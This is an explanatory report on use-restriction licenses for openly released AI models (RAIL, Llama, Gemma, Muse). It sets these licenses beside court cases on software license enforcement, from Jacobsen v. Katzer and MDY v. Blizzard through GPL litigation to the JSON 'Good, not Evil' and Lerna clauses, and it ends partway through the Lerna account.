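# Use Restrictions on Openly Released AI Models: Enforcement and Government Exemptions

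## Downloadable models and the conditions attached to them

Many AI developers publish models that anyone can download, and a good share of them attach a license that forbids certain uses, such as weapons work, surveillance or harassment. A use restriction is a license term that limits what people may do with a model or who may use it. The licensor is the party that publishes the model and sets the terms. Researchers proposed licenses with use restrictions for AI in 2018, and developers adopted them quickly from 2022. By late 2026, Google and Meta, two of the largest companies that had relied on these licenses, had each released a new model without use restrictions.

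### What a licensor gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Software designed to run the model uses these numbers to answer questions, write code or draw pictures. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download and run on their own computers, whatever the license terms. A hosted model stays on a provider's servers, and people use it over the internet.

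Even very large models can now run outside data centers. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it fits on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who runs it that way doesn't need to send Meta a prompt, an output or an account name.

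Anyone with a copy of a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose, to adjust its weights for a new task. Meta recommends software for doing this. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, which is presumably why Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, covering a model family from 2025, tells users not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

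People who download a model can post copies of their own. The AI tools company Unsloth converted Muse Spark Open to another file format and posted the result, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under its own account on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The file still carries the label of Meta's license, but Meta no longer controls it. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants of Gemma, the company's open-weight family, and Google has no way to turn them off.

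An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses that a license or service agreement makes binding, either by containing the list or by referring to a separate document. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. A provider of hosted models can impose the penalties Klyman describes, such as capping the number of queries a user can send or banning the account, because its users have accounts. If someone breaks the rules with a downloaded copy, the licensor can only complain and, in the end, sue.

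Both arrangements can apply to the same model. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum whether some home-made tools built around Gemma 4 broke the rules. Google's service terms and prohibited use policy applied because the requests went through Google's servers. If Dawid_M had downloaded the weights, the model would have been governed by the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses.

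Hosting companies fall between these two cases. They run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. Meta names Together AI, Fireworks AI and several others as hosts for Muse Spark Open. A hosting company can cut off its own customers, whether or not the licensor can.

### What the terms forbid

Bans on harmful uses take up the most space in these policies. Meta's list for Llama 4 ranges from fraud and malware to "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while weapons and surveillance each appeared explicitly in only seven.

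Much of this repeats the criminal law. One item on Meta's list is "Any other criminal activity", but a software license is unlikely to deter a trafficker who is not deterred by prison. Terms that cover otherwise legal conduct could have some effect of their own. Llama 4's policy, for example, bars use in operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. The license of BLOOM, a multilingual language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022, forbids predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, which a police force might lawfully want to do.

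Military use is the clearest case of a ban on lawful activity. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta kept those words for Llama 4, adding references to the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. The organizations this excludes are large, and some are governments. Meta has since waived the ban for several of those governments.

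Other restrictions depend on who the user is. For the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, Meta withholds the license from individuals living in the European Union and companies with a principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of finished products. A developer in Berlin may therefore use an app that someone elsewhere built on Llama 4, but has no permission to download the weights and build one.

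Some licenses also set terms by the user's size or revenue. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, lets organizations with "total annual revenue below USD $1M" use its core models for free, while larger ones may need a paid license. Meta describes the terms for Muse Spark Open as "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. These rules protect the licensor's income, and the companies don't present them as safety measures.

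Attribution is the mildest condition. Even the Apache license requires anyone who passes on a model to include what Techzine calls "a notice of attribution". This requirement doesn't limit what the recipient can use the model for.

Most users get their copy of a model second- or third-hand, so a ban meant to apply to every copy must be drafted with some care. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, written for earlier Gemma versions, addresses this with two clauses. One makes a separate policy part of the contract, "hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". The other lets people who modify Gemma add their own terms if these do not conflict with Google's. Google also reserves the right in its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) to update the list of prohibited uses, so it can change the rules after someone downloads the model, although it cannot alter the downloaded file.

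### Responsible AI Licenses

The best-known template for such terms is the Responsible AI License (RAIL), a family of licenses that forbid listed harmful uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same ban. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the fullest early case for it. The paper started from a choice that developers worried about misuse repeatedly faced. They could release everything without restrictions, or they could hold back, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it first published only a much smaller version of its text generator GPT-2. Ethical guidelines did not solve the problem because nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow.

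A license, they argued, already has the necessary parts. It names a licensor who owns rights in the work and a licensee who receives permission, identifies the property, and sets out the restrictions. Software companies had long used the last part to forbid copying outside a firm or use in particular countries. Contractor and colleagues proposed to put behavior there. They meant "license" in the sense of a contract, and were frank that enforcing one falls to the owner, who must be ready to go to court or to arbitration. (Whether a court would treat a license on model weights as binding was less certain than this makes it sound.)

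McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed only four developers who had adopted these licenses. The developers wanted to share their work but felt uneasy about some of what people might do with it. One said that the team had no expertise in licensing and lacked the resources to adapt a license.

Partly to meet that need, the RAIL group put a license generator online in March 2024. The user chooses between research-only, proprietary and open release, and says whether the license covers a model, source code or an application. Every license includes ten mandatory bans, and the user can add any of fifteen optional ones. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made 308 licenses with the generator in fourteen months. They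 often chose clauses against deception and fake news, and rarely those about warfare or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users found it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone.

### Why none of this counts as open source

A model with use restrictions does not meet the open-source movement's definition of "open source", although people often use the term for any downloadable model. The movement builds on four freedoms: to run the software for any purpose, to study how it works, to redistribute it, and to distribute modified versions. A ban on military use contradicts the first freedom, however good the reason for the ban. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, began work on a version for AI partly because licenses with use restrictions were spreading, and it kept the four freedoms in that version.

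A practical argument for the principle is that developers assemble products from many components, and if each came with its own list of forbidden purposes, someone would have to check the product against every list. Klyman's 127 restrictions suggest how much checking that could involve, and Klyman warns that the variety may fragment the supply chain.

Even a model with an unrestricted license may not be fully open source. When Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, praised its "true open source licence". But Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Brock said the model was not fully open source because Meta had kept back the training data and code.

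### How common the restrictions are

In September 2022, 209 models on Hugging Face carried a RAIL license, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024 the number was 41,700 and the share 24%. The 2025 count by McDuff and colleagues covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Use-restricting licenses accounted for 12.1% and open-source ones for 61.5%. (These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than all the licensed models together.)

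McDuff and colleagues present this as growing adoption. In absolute terms it is, since 12.1% of 650,000 is nearly 79,000 models, almost double the January 2024 figure, but the share had halved. In these counts, an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with millions of users. Text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses in the 2024 data, because of Stable Diffusion. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind two open-source licenses and the Creative Commons family, as McDuff and colleagues had found a year earlier. More than a million of the 1.7 million models had no license.

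In mid-2025, the prominent model families with use restrictions still included Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Falcon, while Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had none. Two of the prominent restricted families have since changed their approach.

| Family | Earlier terms | Latest releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemma | Gemma Terms of Use, with a prohibited use policy | Gemma 4 (2026): Apache 2.0 |
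| Meta's Llama, then Muse | Llama license, with an acceptable use policy | Muse Glimmer (August 2026): Apache 2.0; Muse Spark Open (October 2026): Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

The models that Google and Meta have released under the Apache license are small. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts Muse Glimmer at 30 billion. Meta wrote its own license for the far bigger Muse Spark Open. The announcement mentions only commercial limits, but the license may contain other restrictions, so the announcement is weak evidence that Meta has stopped banning particular uses of its strongest open-weight models.

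### When a restriction constrains someone

In this report, a restriction constrains an actor only if it changes what the actor does. A ban on missile work does not constrain a hospital that never meant to build a missile, even though the hospital complies with it.

Contractor and colleagues advise a licensor to ask three questions about any term. How would I detect a violation? What would the consequences be? What means of enforcement do I have? Seen from the user's side, the same questions give a rough test, the compliance inequality. A user who weighs only costs will obey when

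*gain from breach < chance of detection × chance of enforcement × loss if enforced*

The gain is how much more the forbidden use is worth to the user than the best permitted alternative. Detection means the licensor learns of the breach and can identify who is responsible. The chance of enforcement is the chance that a detected breach has consequences. For that, the licensor needs a legal right to rely on, a party within reach of a court or some other pressure, and the will to spend money and risk goodwill on the dispute. The loss covers damages, legal fees, withdrawal of a product from sale, and embarrassment.

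In a hypothetical case, a firm expects to earn $50,000 from a forbidden use. It estimates a 5% chance of detection, a 10% chance of enforcement if detected, and a $2 million loss if the license is enforced. The expected loss is only $10,000, so the firm expects to profit from the breach. A bigger penalty is a poor remedy, because the loss would have to exceed $10 million to deter the firm. If the model is hosted instead, the provider can watch the traffic and close the account. With detection at 50% and enforcement at 90%, a loss of $120,000 is enough to deter the firm. Because the terms multiply, the expected loss is zero if any of them is zero, so even a harsh license does not deter a user whom nobody can find.

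A restriction's effect depends on how likely the user thinks enforcement is, so a cautious legal department may obey a term that no licensor has ever enforced.

If an unrestricted model does the job almost as well, the left-hand side of the inequality, the gain from breaking the license, shrinks to the difference in quality between the two models. The user then has little reason to break the license and does the forbidden thing with the unrestricted model instead. The inequality holds and the licensor sees perfect compliance, but the harm still happens. This is a realistic outcome for any use that does not need the very best model, because most licensed models on Hugging Face are under open-source terms.

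The inequality also leaves out users who do not calculate whether to obey. Some obey because they agree with the ban, and others because their employer routinely checks every license. Contractor and colleagues were counting on such users as well as on the courts. They hoped that licenses would help establish norms of responsible use and signal that a developer took the matter seriously. A term can constrain such a user even when there is no chance of detection, but only if the user has read it and would otherwise have done what it prohibits.

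## What courts have enforced in software licenses

Use restrictions on AI models rest on the same legal basis as open-source software licenses, which people have been taking to court for more than twenty years. Users of open-source software usually pay nothing and sign nothing, but copyright still lets its owners hold them to terms. US law reserves certain acts for the owner of a work, chiefly copying, adapting and distributing it. Anyone else needs permission, and an owner who can refuse permission can also attach terms to it. A company that ignores the terms has a hard time defending itself, because it either broke a license it had accepted or copied the software without the right to do so.

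The remedies for breaking a license term depend largely on whether a court reads it as a condition or a covenant. Breaking a condition ends the user's permission, so any further copying infringes copyright. A covenant is only a promise, so the permission survives if the user breaks it, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* lists the advantages of a copyright claim, which include an easier path to an injunction (a court order to stop) and the possibility of legal fees and of damages at a level set by statute. These advantages matter for free software because an owner who charges nothing will struggle to prove a financial loss.

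### Jacobsen v. Katzer

The leading US case on the distinction is Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen ran JMRI, a volunteer project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product and accused JMRI of infringing a patent. Jacobsen sued in 2006 to clear the project of infringement, and added a copyright claim because Katzer's product contained JMRI files.

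JMRI had released the files under the Artistic License, an early open-source license that lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the software if they meet certain requirements. Katzer neither described the changes to the files nor passed on the licensing information (Stanford CIS, 2008). The versions Katzer distributed also lacked the authors' names and JMRI's copyright notices.

Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Katzer while the case went on. The district court refused. It considered the license "intentionally broad" and thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. This mattered because judges applying the law of the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) then presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases but not in contract cases.

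The appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases, and in August 2008 that court disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. It looked first at the license's wording. The license's stated purpose is to set out the "conditions" for copying, and it grants the rights to copy, modify and distribute "provided that" the user meets them. Under California contract law, as Filewrapper notes, "provided that" normally creates a condition. The court also held that an author who charges nothing can still have an economic interest to protect, because credit and a record of changes lead users back to the original project, where some become contributors. According to a court filing on JMRI's website, no appellate court had interpreted an open-source license before.

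The case is the most famous victory for open-source licensing, but its practical results were modest. The Federal Circuit sent it back, and in January 2009 the district court refused the injunction a second time. The Supreme Court had recently tightened the standard, and Jacobsen had not shown that real harm was likely. In December 2009 the judge ruled for Jacobsen on several of the copyright questions. Jacobsen got an injunction only when the parties settled in February 2010, after four years of litigation. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against copying JMRI's files.

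### MDY v. Blizzard and the limits of a condition

The words "provided that" can turn a license's demand for credit into a condition. Arne's paper *Jacobsen v. Katzer* noted that the *Jacobsen* decision had implications well outside open source. Two years after that decision, the Ninth Circuit limited licensors' ability to turn other demands into conditions with the same words.

Blizzard makes the online game World of Warcraft, and its terms of use forbid bots, programs that play in a person's place. MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels automatically. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them. A lower court agreed, and Blizzard won a $6.5 million judgment, which, as Entertainment Law Matters reported, the Ninth Circuit reversed. (A separate claim, that Glider evaded Blizzard's technical measures for detecting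 bots, survived.)

In *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the user exceeds what the license permits in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) describes this required link between the term and the right as a "nexus." For example, Blizzard's terms prohibit both modifying the game without permission and spoiling it for other players. A player who makes an unauthorized modified version infringes copyright because adapting the work is one of Blizzard's exclusive rights. Spoiling the game for others breaks the terms but does not infringe copyright, because it involves none of those rights.

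Blizzard argued that players who ran the game with a bot infringed its copyright. Running a program copies it into the computer's working memory, and Blizzard had permitted those copies only to players without bots. The court rejected this argument because it would let any software company turn "any disfavored conduct during software use" into copyright infringement. Using Glider caused no additional copying of the game.

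If a license requires anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its source code, breaking that rule involves distributing copies, which is an exclusive right of the copyright owner. A user who violates a ban on surveillance makes the same temporary copies as someone forecasting the weather, and differs only in what they do with the output, which copyright does not cover. A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's *Ninth Circuit Ruling in MDY v. Blizzard* worried that the decision could also reduce the duty to publish source code to a mere promise. That seems unlikely, because the duty arises when someone distributes the software. *Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the question of how the ruling fits with Jacobsen. The answer is probably the same, because Katzer's omissions occurred while copying and distributing files.

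A drafter can narrow the gap by permitting copying only for a stated purpose, such as research. A company that downloads the program for any other purpose then makes an unlicensed copy. This works less well against someone who downloads it for research and later changes plans. The Ninth Circuit also treated payment as a special case, since a user who keeps using a work without paying for it may arguably infringe. By that logic, a licensor's revenue terms would be easier to enforce through copyright than its ban on surveillance.

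The MDY decision left contract claims alone, so a licensor can still sue over a broken covenant. It then has to prove that a contract exists and usually that the breach caused a loss. (Whether any of this carries over to model weights depends on whether copyright protects them at all.)

### Copyleft in court

Most lawsuits over open-source terms concern copyleft, the rule that anyone who distributes a modified version must share it on the same terms. The best-known copyleft license is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux operating system and requires distributors to offer the source code.

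The first important judgment came from Germany. Harald Welte, who co-wrote Linux's firewall software, found that Sitecom was selling a wireless router containing that software without supplying the license text or the source code. A Munich court issued a preliminary injunction in April 2004 and upheld it in May. It found the GPL's terms valid under German law and held that Sitecom had lost its permission to distribute the software by breaking them. Welte sought no damages in that proceeding, but an order to stop sales is serious for a company with routers already in shops.

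In *Artifex v. Hancom*, a federal court in California refused in April 2017 to dismiss contract and copyright claims over an alleged breach of an open-source license. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files, under a copyleft license for free or under a commercial license for a fee. Hancom, a South Korean software company, built Ghostscript into its word processor but neither paid nor published its source code. The company had stated on its website that it used Ghostscript under the GPL, which helped Artifex argue that Hancom had agreed to the license. Artifex could also calculate its loss from its commercial price list, which most open-source authors lack. The parties settled in December 2017, a year after Artifex sued, and did not disclose the terms.

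The largest sum came from France, in the case that took the longest. Entr'Ouvert, a small software firm, publishes a login library called Lasso under either the GPL or a paid license. The telecoms company Orange used Lasso in a system it built for the French government's public services portal. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. In 2019 and 2021, French courts held that it could sue only for breach of contract and rejected its copyright claim. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal awarded Entr'Ouvert €800,000: €500,000 for lost earnings, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm. It also ordered Orange to contribute to the firm's legal costs.

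Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015 over Linux code in one of its products. The court dismissed the claim in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown precisely which protected parts of the product were his own work, and an appeal failed in 2019. Authorship is hard to prove in such cases because thousands of people have written parts of Linux.

### The Vizio case

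*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* could get around that obstacle by letting customers sue. The Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free software, bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018 and found Linux and other GPL software on it. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV* (2026) reports that Vizio tried six times to supply the source code and failed each time. The Conservancy sued in October 2021. It is suing as a buyer of the TV, not as an author of the code, and claims that the GPL is a contract between the developers and Vizio that also gives buyers rights. It wants the source code and has not asked for money.

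Vizio first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is purely a matter of copyright. In May 2022, as LWN reported, a federal judge held that the promise to provide source code is separate from anything that copyright law grants, and sent the case back to the California state court. Vizio raised the argument again there and lost in December 2023.

The rulings since then have gone both ways. On December 4, 2025, Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). Leal later ruled for Vizio on the narrower point that this version of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software or to keep the device working afterwards. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed a right to a device that still works after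 modification. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that in February 2026 Leal dropped the tentative ruling, which was not binding, and decided that whether Vizio owed the code was unsettled and turned partly on disputed evidence, so it needed a trial.

The trial date keeps moving. Kühn (2026) complained in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, on the Software Freedom Conservancy's blog, that Leal took a January 2026 date off the calendar about an hour before a hearing. PPC Land gave August 10 as the next date, but the Conservancy's case page gives only "late 2026" and lists the case as ongoing. Whether a buyer can enforce the GPL therefore remains undecided eight years after the purchase.

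### Restrictions added to a copyleft license

*Neo4j v. PureThink* involves the license term closest to a use restriction. Neo4j sells a database and once offered its enterprise edition to the public for free under the Affero GPL (AGPL), a variant of the GPL for software that runs over a network. In May 2018, Neo4j kept the AGPL's text but added the Commons Clause, a short rider that bans selling the software and certain commercial support services. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, removed the rider and offered the software as free and open source.

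Suhy relied on a sentence in the AGPL that lets recipients remove any "further restriction" attached to a program under the license. The trial court read the sentence more narrowly. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes the court's reasoning that the AGPL defines "you" as the licensee, so its ban on further restrictions applies to people who receive the software and pass it on, and the original owner can still add restrictions. The court ordered Suhy to stop describing the version without the restriction as free and open source.

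In 2022 the Ninth Circuit left that order in place. Mitchell (2022) points out that the court marked its decision as unpublished and without value as precedent. It was also an appeal against a temporary order only, as Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, stressed at the time. The trial court went on to award Neo4j about $597,000 in July 2024, largely for the removal of the rider. Suhy appealed again, this time without a lawyer, having spent all his savings in the lower court, according to Slashdot's *An Appeals Court May Kill a GNU GPL Software License* (2025). The Conservancy filed a brief in support. But the appeal ended in a voluntary dismissal, as Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, reports, so no appeals court has fully reviewed the trial court's reading. (Kühn was an expert witness for the defendants and helped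 write the AGPL, so he is hardly neutral, though he is well placed to know what the drafters intended.)

The same question has come up again with OnlyOffice, an office suite under the AGPL. OnlyOffice requires anyone who redistributes the software to keep its logo but denies them permission to use its trademarks. In March 2026, a group of European companies announced a version without the logo, and OnlyOffice accused them of breaking the license. Westerik (2026), a Dutch lawyer, argues in *The Logo Trap* that the two terms together make a lawful modified version impossible and that recipients may therefore remove the logo requirement. Westerik acknowledges that no court has settled the point.

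The safe course for a licensor who wants an enforceable restriction is to write a new license, which even Kühn accepts Neo4j could have done. Neo4j's win is also little evidence of whether restrictions on end users can be enforced. Neo4j sued a competitor who had publicly removed a term and advertised the result, so it did not have to find a customer who was quietly using the database in a forbidden way.

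### Who got caught, and how

| Case | Term at issue | Outcome | Time from filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welte v. Sitecom | Provide license text and source code | Injunction | Weeks |
| Jacobsen v. Katzer | Give credit, describe changes | Settlement: $100,000 and an injunction | 4 years |
| MDY v. Blizzard | Don't use bots | Copyright claim failed | 4 years |
| Artifex v. Hancom | Publish source code or pay | Confidential settlement | 1 year |
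| Entr'Ouvert v. Orange | Publish source code or pay | €800,000 | 13 years |
| Hellwig v. VMware | Publish source code | Claim failed | 4 years |
| Neo4j v. PureThink | Keep the added restriction | About $597,000 | Nearly 6 years |
| Conservancy v. Vizio | Provide source code | Awaiting trial at last report | 5 years so far |

All the terms that courts enforced govern what people must do when they distribute software. Blizzard's ban on bots is the only rule in the table that purely concerns how people use software, and the only one that failed because copyright did not cover the conduct.

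The defendants in these cases were easy to find, and none was an anonymous user who had to be traced. Nearly all were businesses with an address and a product on the market, and several were large. PureThink was tiny, but it was a former partner of the plaintiff and was publishing its version openly.

Violations were easy to detect because the evidence was in the product. Welte could examine a router and the Conservancy could take apart a TV, while Hancom named Ghostscript on its own website. An outsider can also check whether a company has complied by trying to build a working program from the source code it provides. Someone who privately uses software for a prohibited purpose may leave no such evidence. In the compliance inequality, copyleft cases have a high chance of detection, and the difficulty is the chance of enforcement.

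The chance of enforcing a license in court depends heavily on the licensor's money and patience. Entr'Ouvert litigated for thirteen years. Jacobsen and Welte were individuals with a strong personal stake, and Artifex and Neo4j were defending products they sell. The Conservancy raised more than $250,000 in 2026, partly to hire a full-time litigation lawyer. A licensor that gives its software away and earns nothing from the restricted use has much less reason to spend years in court.

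### Enforcement that never reaches a judge

Judgments are a poor measure of how often copyleft works, because most disputes end privately. Welte later founded gpl-violations.org, which by June 2006 reported 100 finished cases, all successful, in or out of court. In the United States, the developers of BusyBox, a set of small programs found in many routers, sued Monsoon Multimedia in September 2007. Monsoon settled within about six weeks. It paid an undisclosed sum, agreed to publish its source code and appointed someone to oversee compliance. A lawyer's letter often achieves the same result without leaving a court record.

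Companies also comply to avoid such letters. Manufacturers that routinely publish their source code never appear in a count of enforcement actions, though the threat of one may be part of why they publish. The short list of judgments therefore almost certainly understates what copyleft has achieved.

Private settlements can also hide abuse. Patrick McHardy, another Linux firewall developer, made demands of many companies in Germany, often over minor breaches, and collected payments from some of them. In 2016 the firewall project suspended McHardy over the practice. Some of those companies probably paid because settling cost less than fighting, so their payments are weak evidence that the claims were strong. No one publishes a list of the complaints that companies ignored, either.

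A licensor could in principle enforce a use restriction just as quietly, but the copyleft settlements are weak evidence that this happens often. Those disputes began when someone found code in a product, and Monsoon settled with people who could ask a court to stop it from distributing that product. A licensor that objects to a user's private conduct has to learn of it some other way, and after MDY it may have only a contract claim against the user.

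## Software licenses that forbid harmful uses

Free software licenses included bans on harmful uses long before AI model licenses did. The University of California barred the South African police from using SPICE, its electronic circuit simulator. Perens, in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, recalls finding the clause around the mid-1990s, when apartheid had ended but the ban still applied to a police force that now had Black officers. The police had never needed a circuit simulator, so the ban had no effect. Its failure prompted Perens to write rules against discrimination by person, group or "field of endeavor" into the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux. Those guidelines later became the Open Source Definition.

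Developers still kept trying to forbid harmful uses through licenses. Accounts of the four best-known attempts since then mention no lawsuits over them and no court ruling on whether such a clause is binding. In the United States, a licensor who sued would face the problem Blizzard had with bots, because a ban on harmful use is hard to connect to copying.

### The GPU project

In 2006, the developers of GPU, a program that pooled the spare computing power of ordinary PCs, added a "no military use" clause to the GPL (Gasperson, *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU*, 2006). The clause, which borrowed its wording from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, barred anyone from running or modifying the program to harm a human being or "through inaction permit any human being to be harmed". It is unclear how a user would violate the part about inaction.

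Tiziano Mengotti, who pushed for the clause, expected people to call it too idealistic, and pointed to amateur radio, where almost every operator respects the rule against commercial use. But that rule is easier to enforce than the clause, because radio operators need a license that a government can take away, and other operators can hear them break the rules. Rene Tegel, the other lead developer, sympathized with the aim but was not sure it belonged in a license.

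Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, told Gasperson that developers have no right to control other people's activities by restricting the software they run. Stallman also thought the requirement had some content, "so we cannot disregard it as legally void". Russ Nelson, a pacifist and a founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, was more sympathetic. Nelson said that people who feel strongly about war sometimes do things they know are ineffectual to make clear that they will not directly support it. Gasperson did not name any military organization that had used GPU or stopped using it.

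### "Good, not Evil"

The best-documented clause comes from Douglas Crockford, who popularized JSON, a simple text format that programs use to exchange data. In late 2002, he published code for reading JSON under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with software if they keep the license notice, and added one line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford (2011), in *The JSON Saga*, a talk about the format's history, explains that he added it because the war on terror had just begun, the president was going after evildoers, and it seemed right to help. Fontana (2017), in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, could not tell whether the line was a joke, a political statement or both.

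The JSON format has no such restriction. But Crockford put the same clause in the licenses of other programs, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and JSMin, which makes it smaller. Many projects included these tools and inherited the clause.

Linux distributors objected to the clause early. In *Apache and the JSON license*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, gwolf (2016) wrote that Debian treated the clause as non-free and had persuaded other projects to change their licenses, but that most projects using this clause kept it. Fedora, another version of Linux, also treated the clause as non-free. In *Good, not Evil in jsmin-php*, Bridon (2009) told a fellow Fedora packager that JSMin was not free software and that he had already had to remove a Python version of it.

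In December 2009, Google Code, which hosted open-source projects, banned Ryan Grove's PHP version of JSMin. A week later, Google released the code of Etherpad, an online editor it had recently acquired, and Grove found at least two versions of JSMin in it. In his post *Etherpad source includes JSMin, which Google Code doesn't allow* (2009), Grove asked whether Google would apply its rule to itself. Google's Chris DiBona then asked Etherpad's maintainers to remove the code. Grove noted that GitHub seemed willing to host JSMin, so the ban did little more than make the project change hosts.

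The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, accepted the clause the longest. Black Duck's *JSON License Limitations* recounts that the foundation had allowed it because it was "clearly a joke", but began to worry that lawyers at companies using its software might take it seriously. In October 2016, Ted Dunning told the foundation's legal mailing list that the license was "substantially hindering downstream adoption". The foundation prohibited the license in November, though Jagielski (2016), in *JSON License and Apache Projects*, conceded that users had raised no real outcry. Projects that already relied on code under the license had until April 30, 2017 to replace it.

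The Apache Software Foundation's current *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* also bans "nonsensical licenses" that forbid evil without saying who decides what evil is. It requires every license to meet the Open Source Definition, so it would also exclude an AI model under a RAIL license. In *Category X for AI*, Burch used the JSON license as the example when explaining the prohibited list to an Apache conference in 2023. The Java library that had caused most of the trouble dropped the clause in 2022, when it moved to the public domain.

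### IBM's permission to do evil

Fontana notes that Crockford refused many developers who asked for a different license over the years. He made an exception for IBM. Crockford told the audience that about once a year, a different IBM lawyer would write to say that the company wanted to use something covered by the clause. The lawyers were fairly sure that IBM would not use it for evil, but they could not speak for its customers, so they asked for a special license. Crockford wrote back that IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" were free to use JSLint for evil, and received a polite thank-you.

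The story comes from Crockford, who told it for laughs and may have embellished it. A video of the talk went online in 2011, but a 2010 Debian mailing list post, *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, had already quoted the exchange and remarked that Crockford "makes exceptions anyway".

If the account is right, IBM's lawyers took seriously a term that nobody had enforced and that its own author found funny. That is rational under the compliance inequality. Enforcement was very unlikely, but IBM had a lot to lose if a court found that it had infringed copyright in a product it sold, and a letter cost almost nothing. Other lawyers worried too. Meeker (2019) writes in *Good and not Evil* that clients had been asking for years what to do about the clause.

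IBM asked for permission because of the clause, but there is no sign that the clause stopped IBM or its customers from doing anything harmful. The waiver then freed IBM, one of the world's largest technology companies, from the restriction, while volunteers at Debian and Fedora still could not ship the same code as free software.

Crockford also made an exception in 2006, when he released a copy of the JSON library under the Apache license so that an Apache project called Abdera could include it. The permission for IBM covered only IBM and those around it, but the Apache license covers anyone who has the copy. *Bug#721072* (Bourg, 2014) reports that in 2009, JSON-lib's author relied on that copy to remove the "Good, not Evil" line from his own library.

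The maintainers of JSHint, an alternative to JSLint built from its code, asked more than 200 contributors for permission to remove the clause. In *JSHint asking nicely*, Pennisi doubts that anyone could have taken them to court and says that deleting the line without explanation would have been much easier. They asked because ignoring the wishes of JSLint's author would have violated their principles.

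### Lerna's list of barred companies

On August 28, 2018, Jamie Kyle changed the license of Lerna, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, to bar a list of organizations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Johns Hopkins University. Because the license named these organizations, a company could tell whether it was barred without having to interpret a word like "evil". But the listed companies couldn't use Lerna for any purpose, even one unrelated to immigration. According to Vice's *Major Open Source Project Revokes Access to Companies That Work with ICE* (2018), the developers had confirmed only two of the companies, Microsoft and Palantir, as users.

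Kyle expected the companies to comply, but was "really excited" about taking one to court if they did not. Kyle had already asked Palantir to stop using the tool. Palantir replied that its contracts were with the part of ICE that investigates serious crimes such as human trafficking, and closed the discussion.

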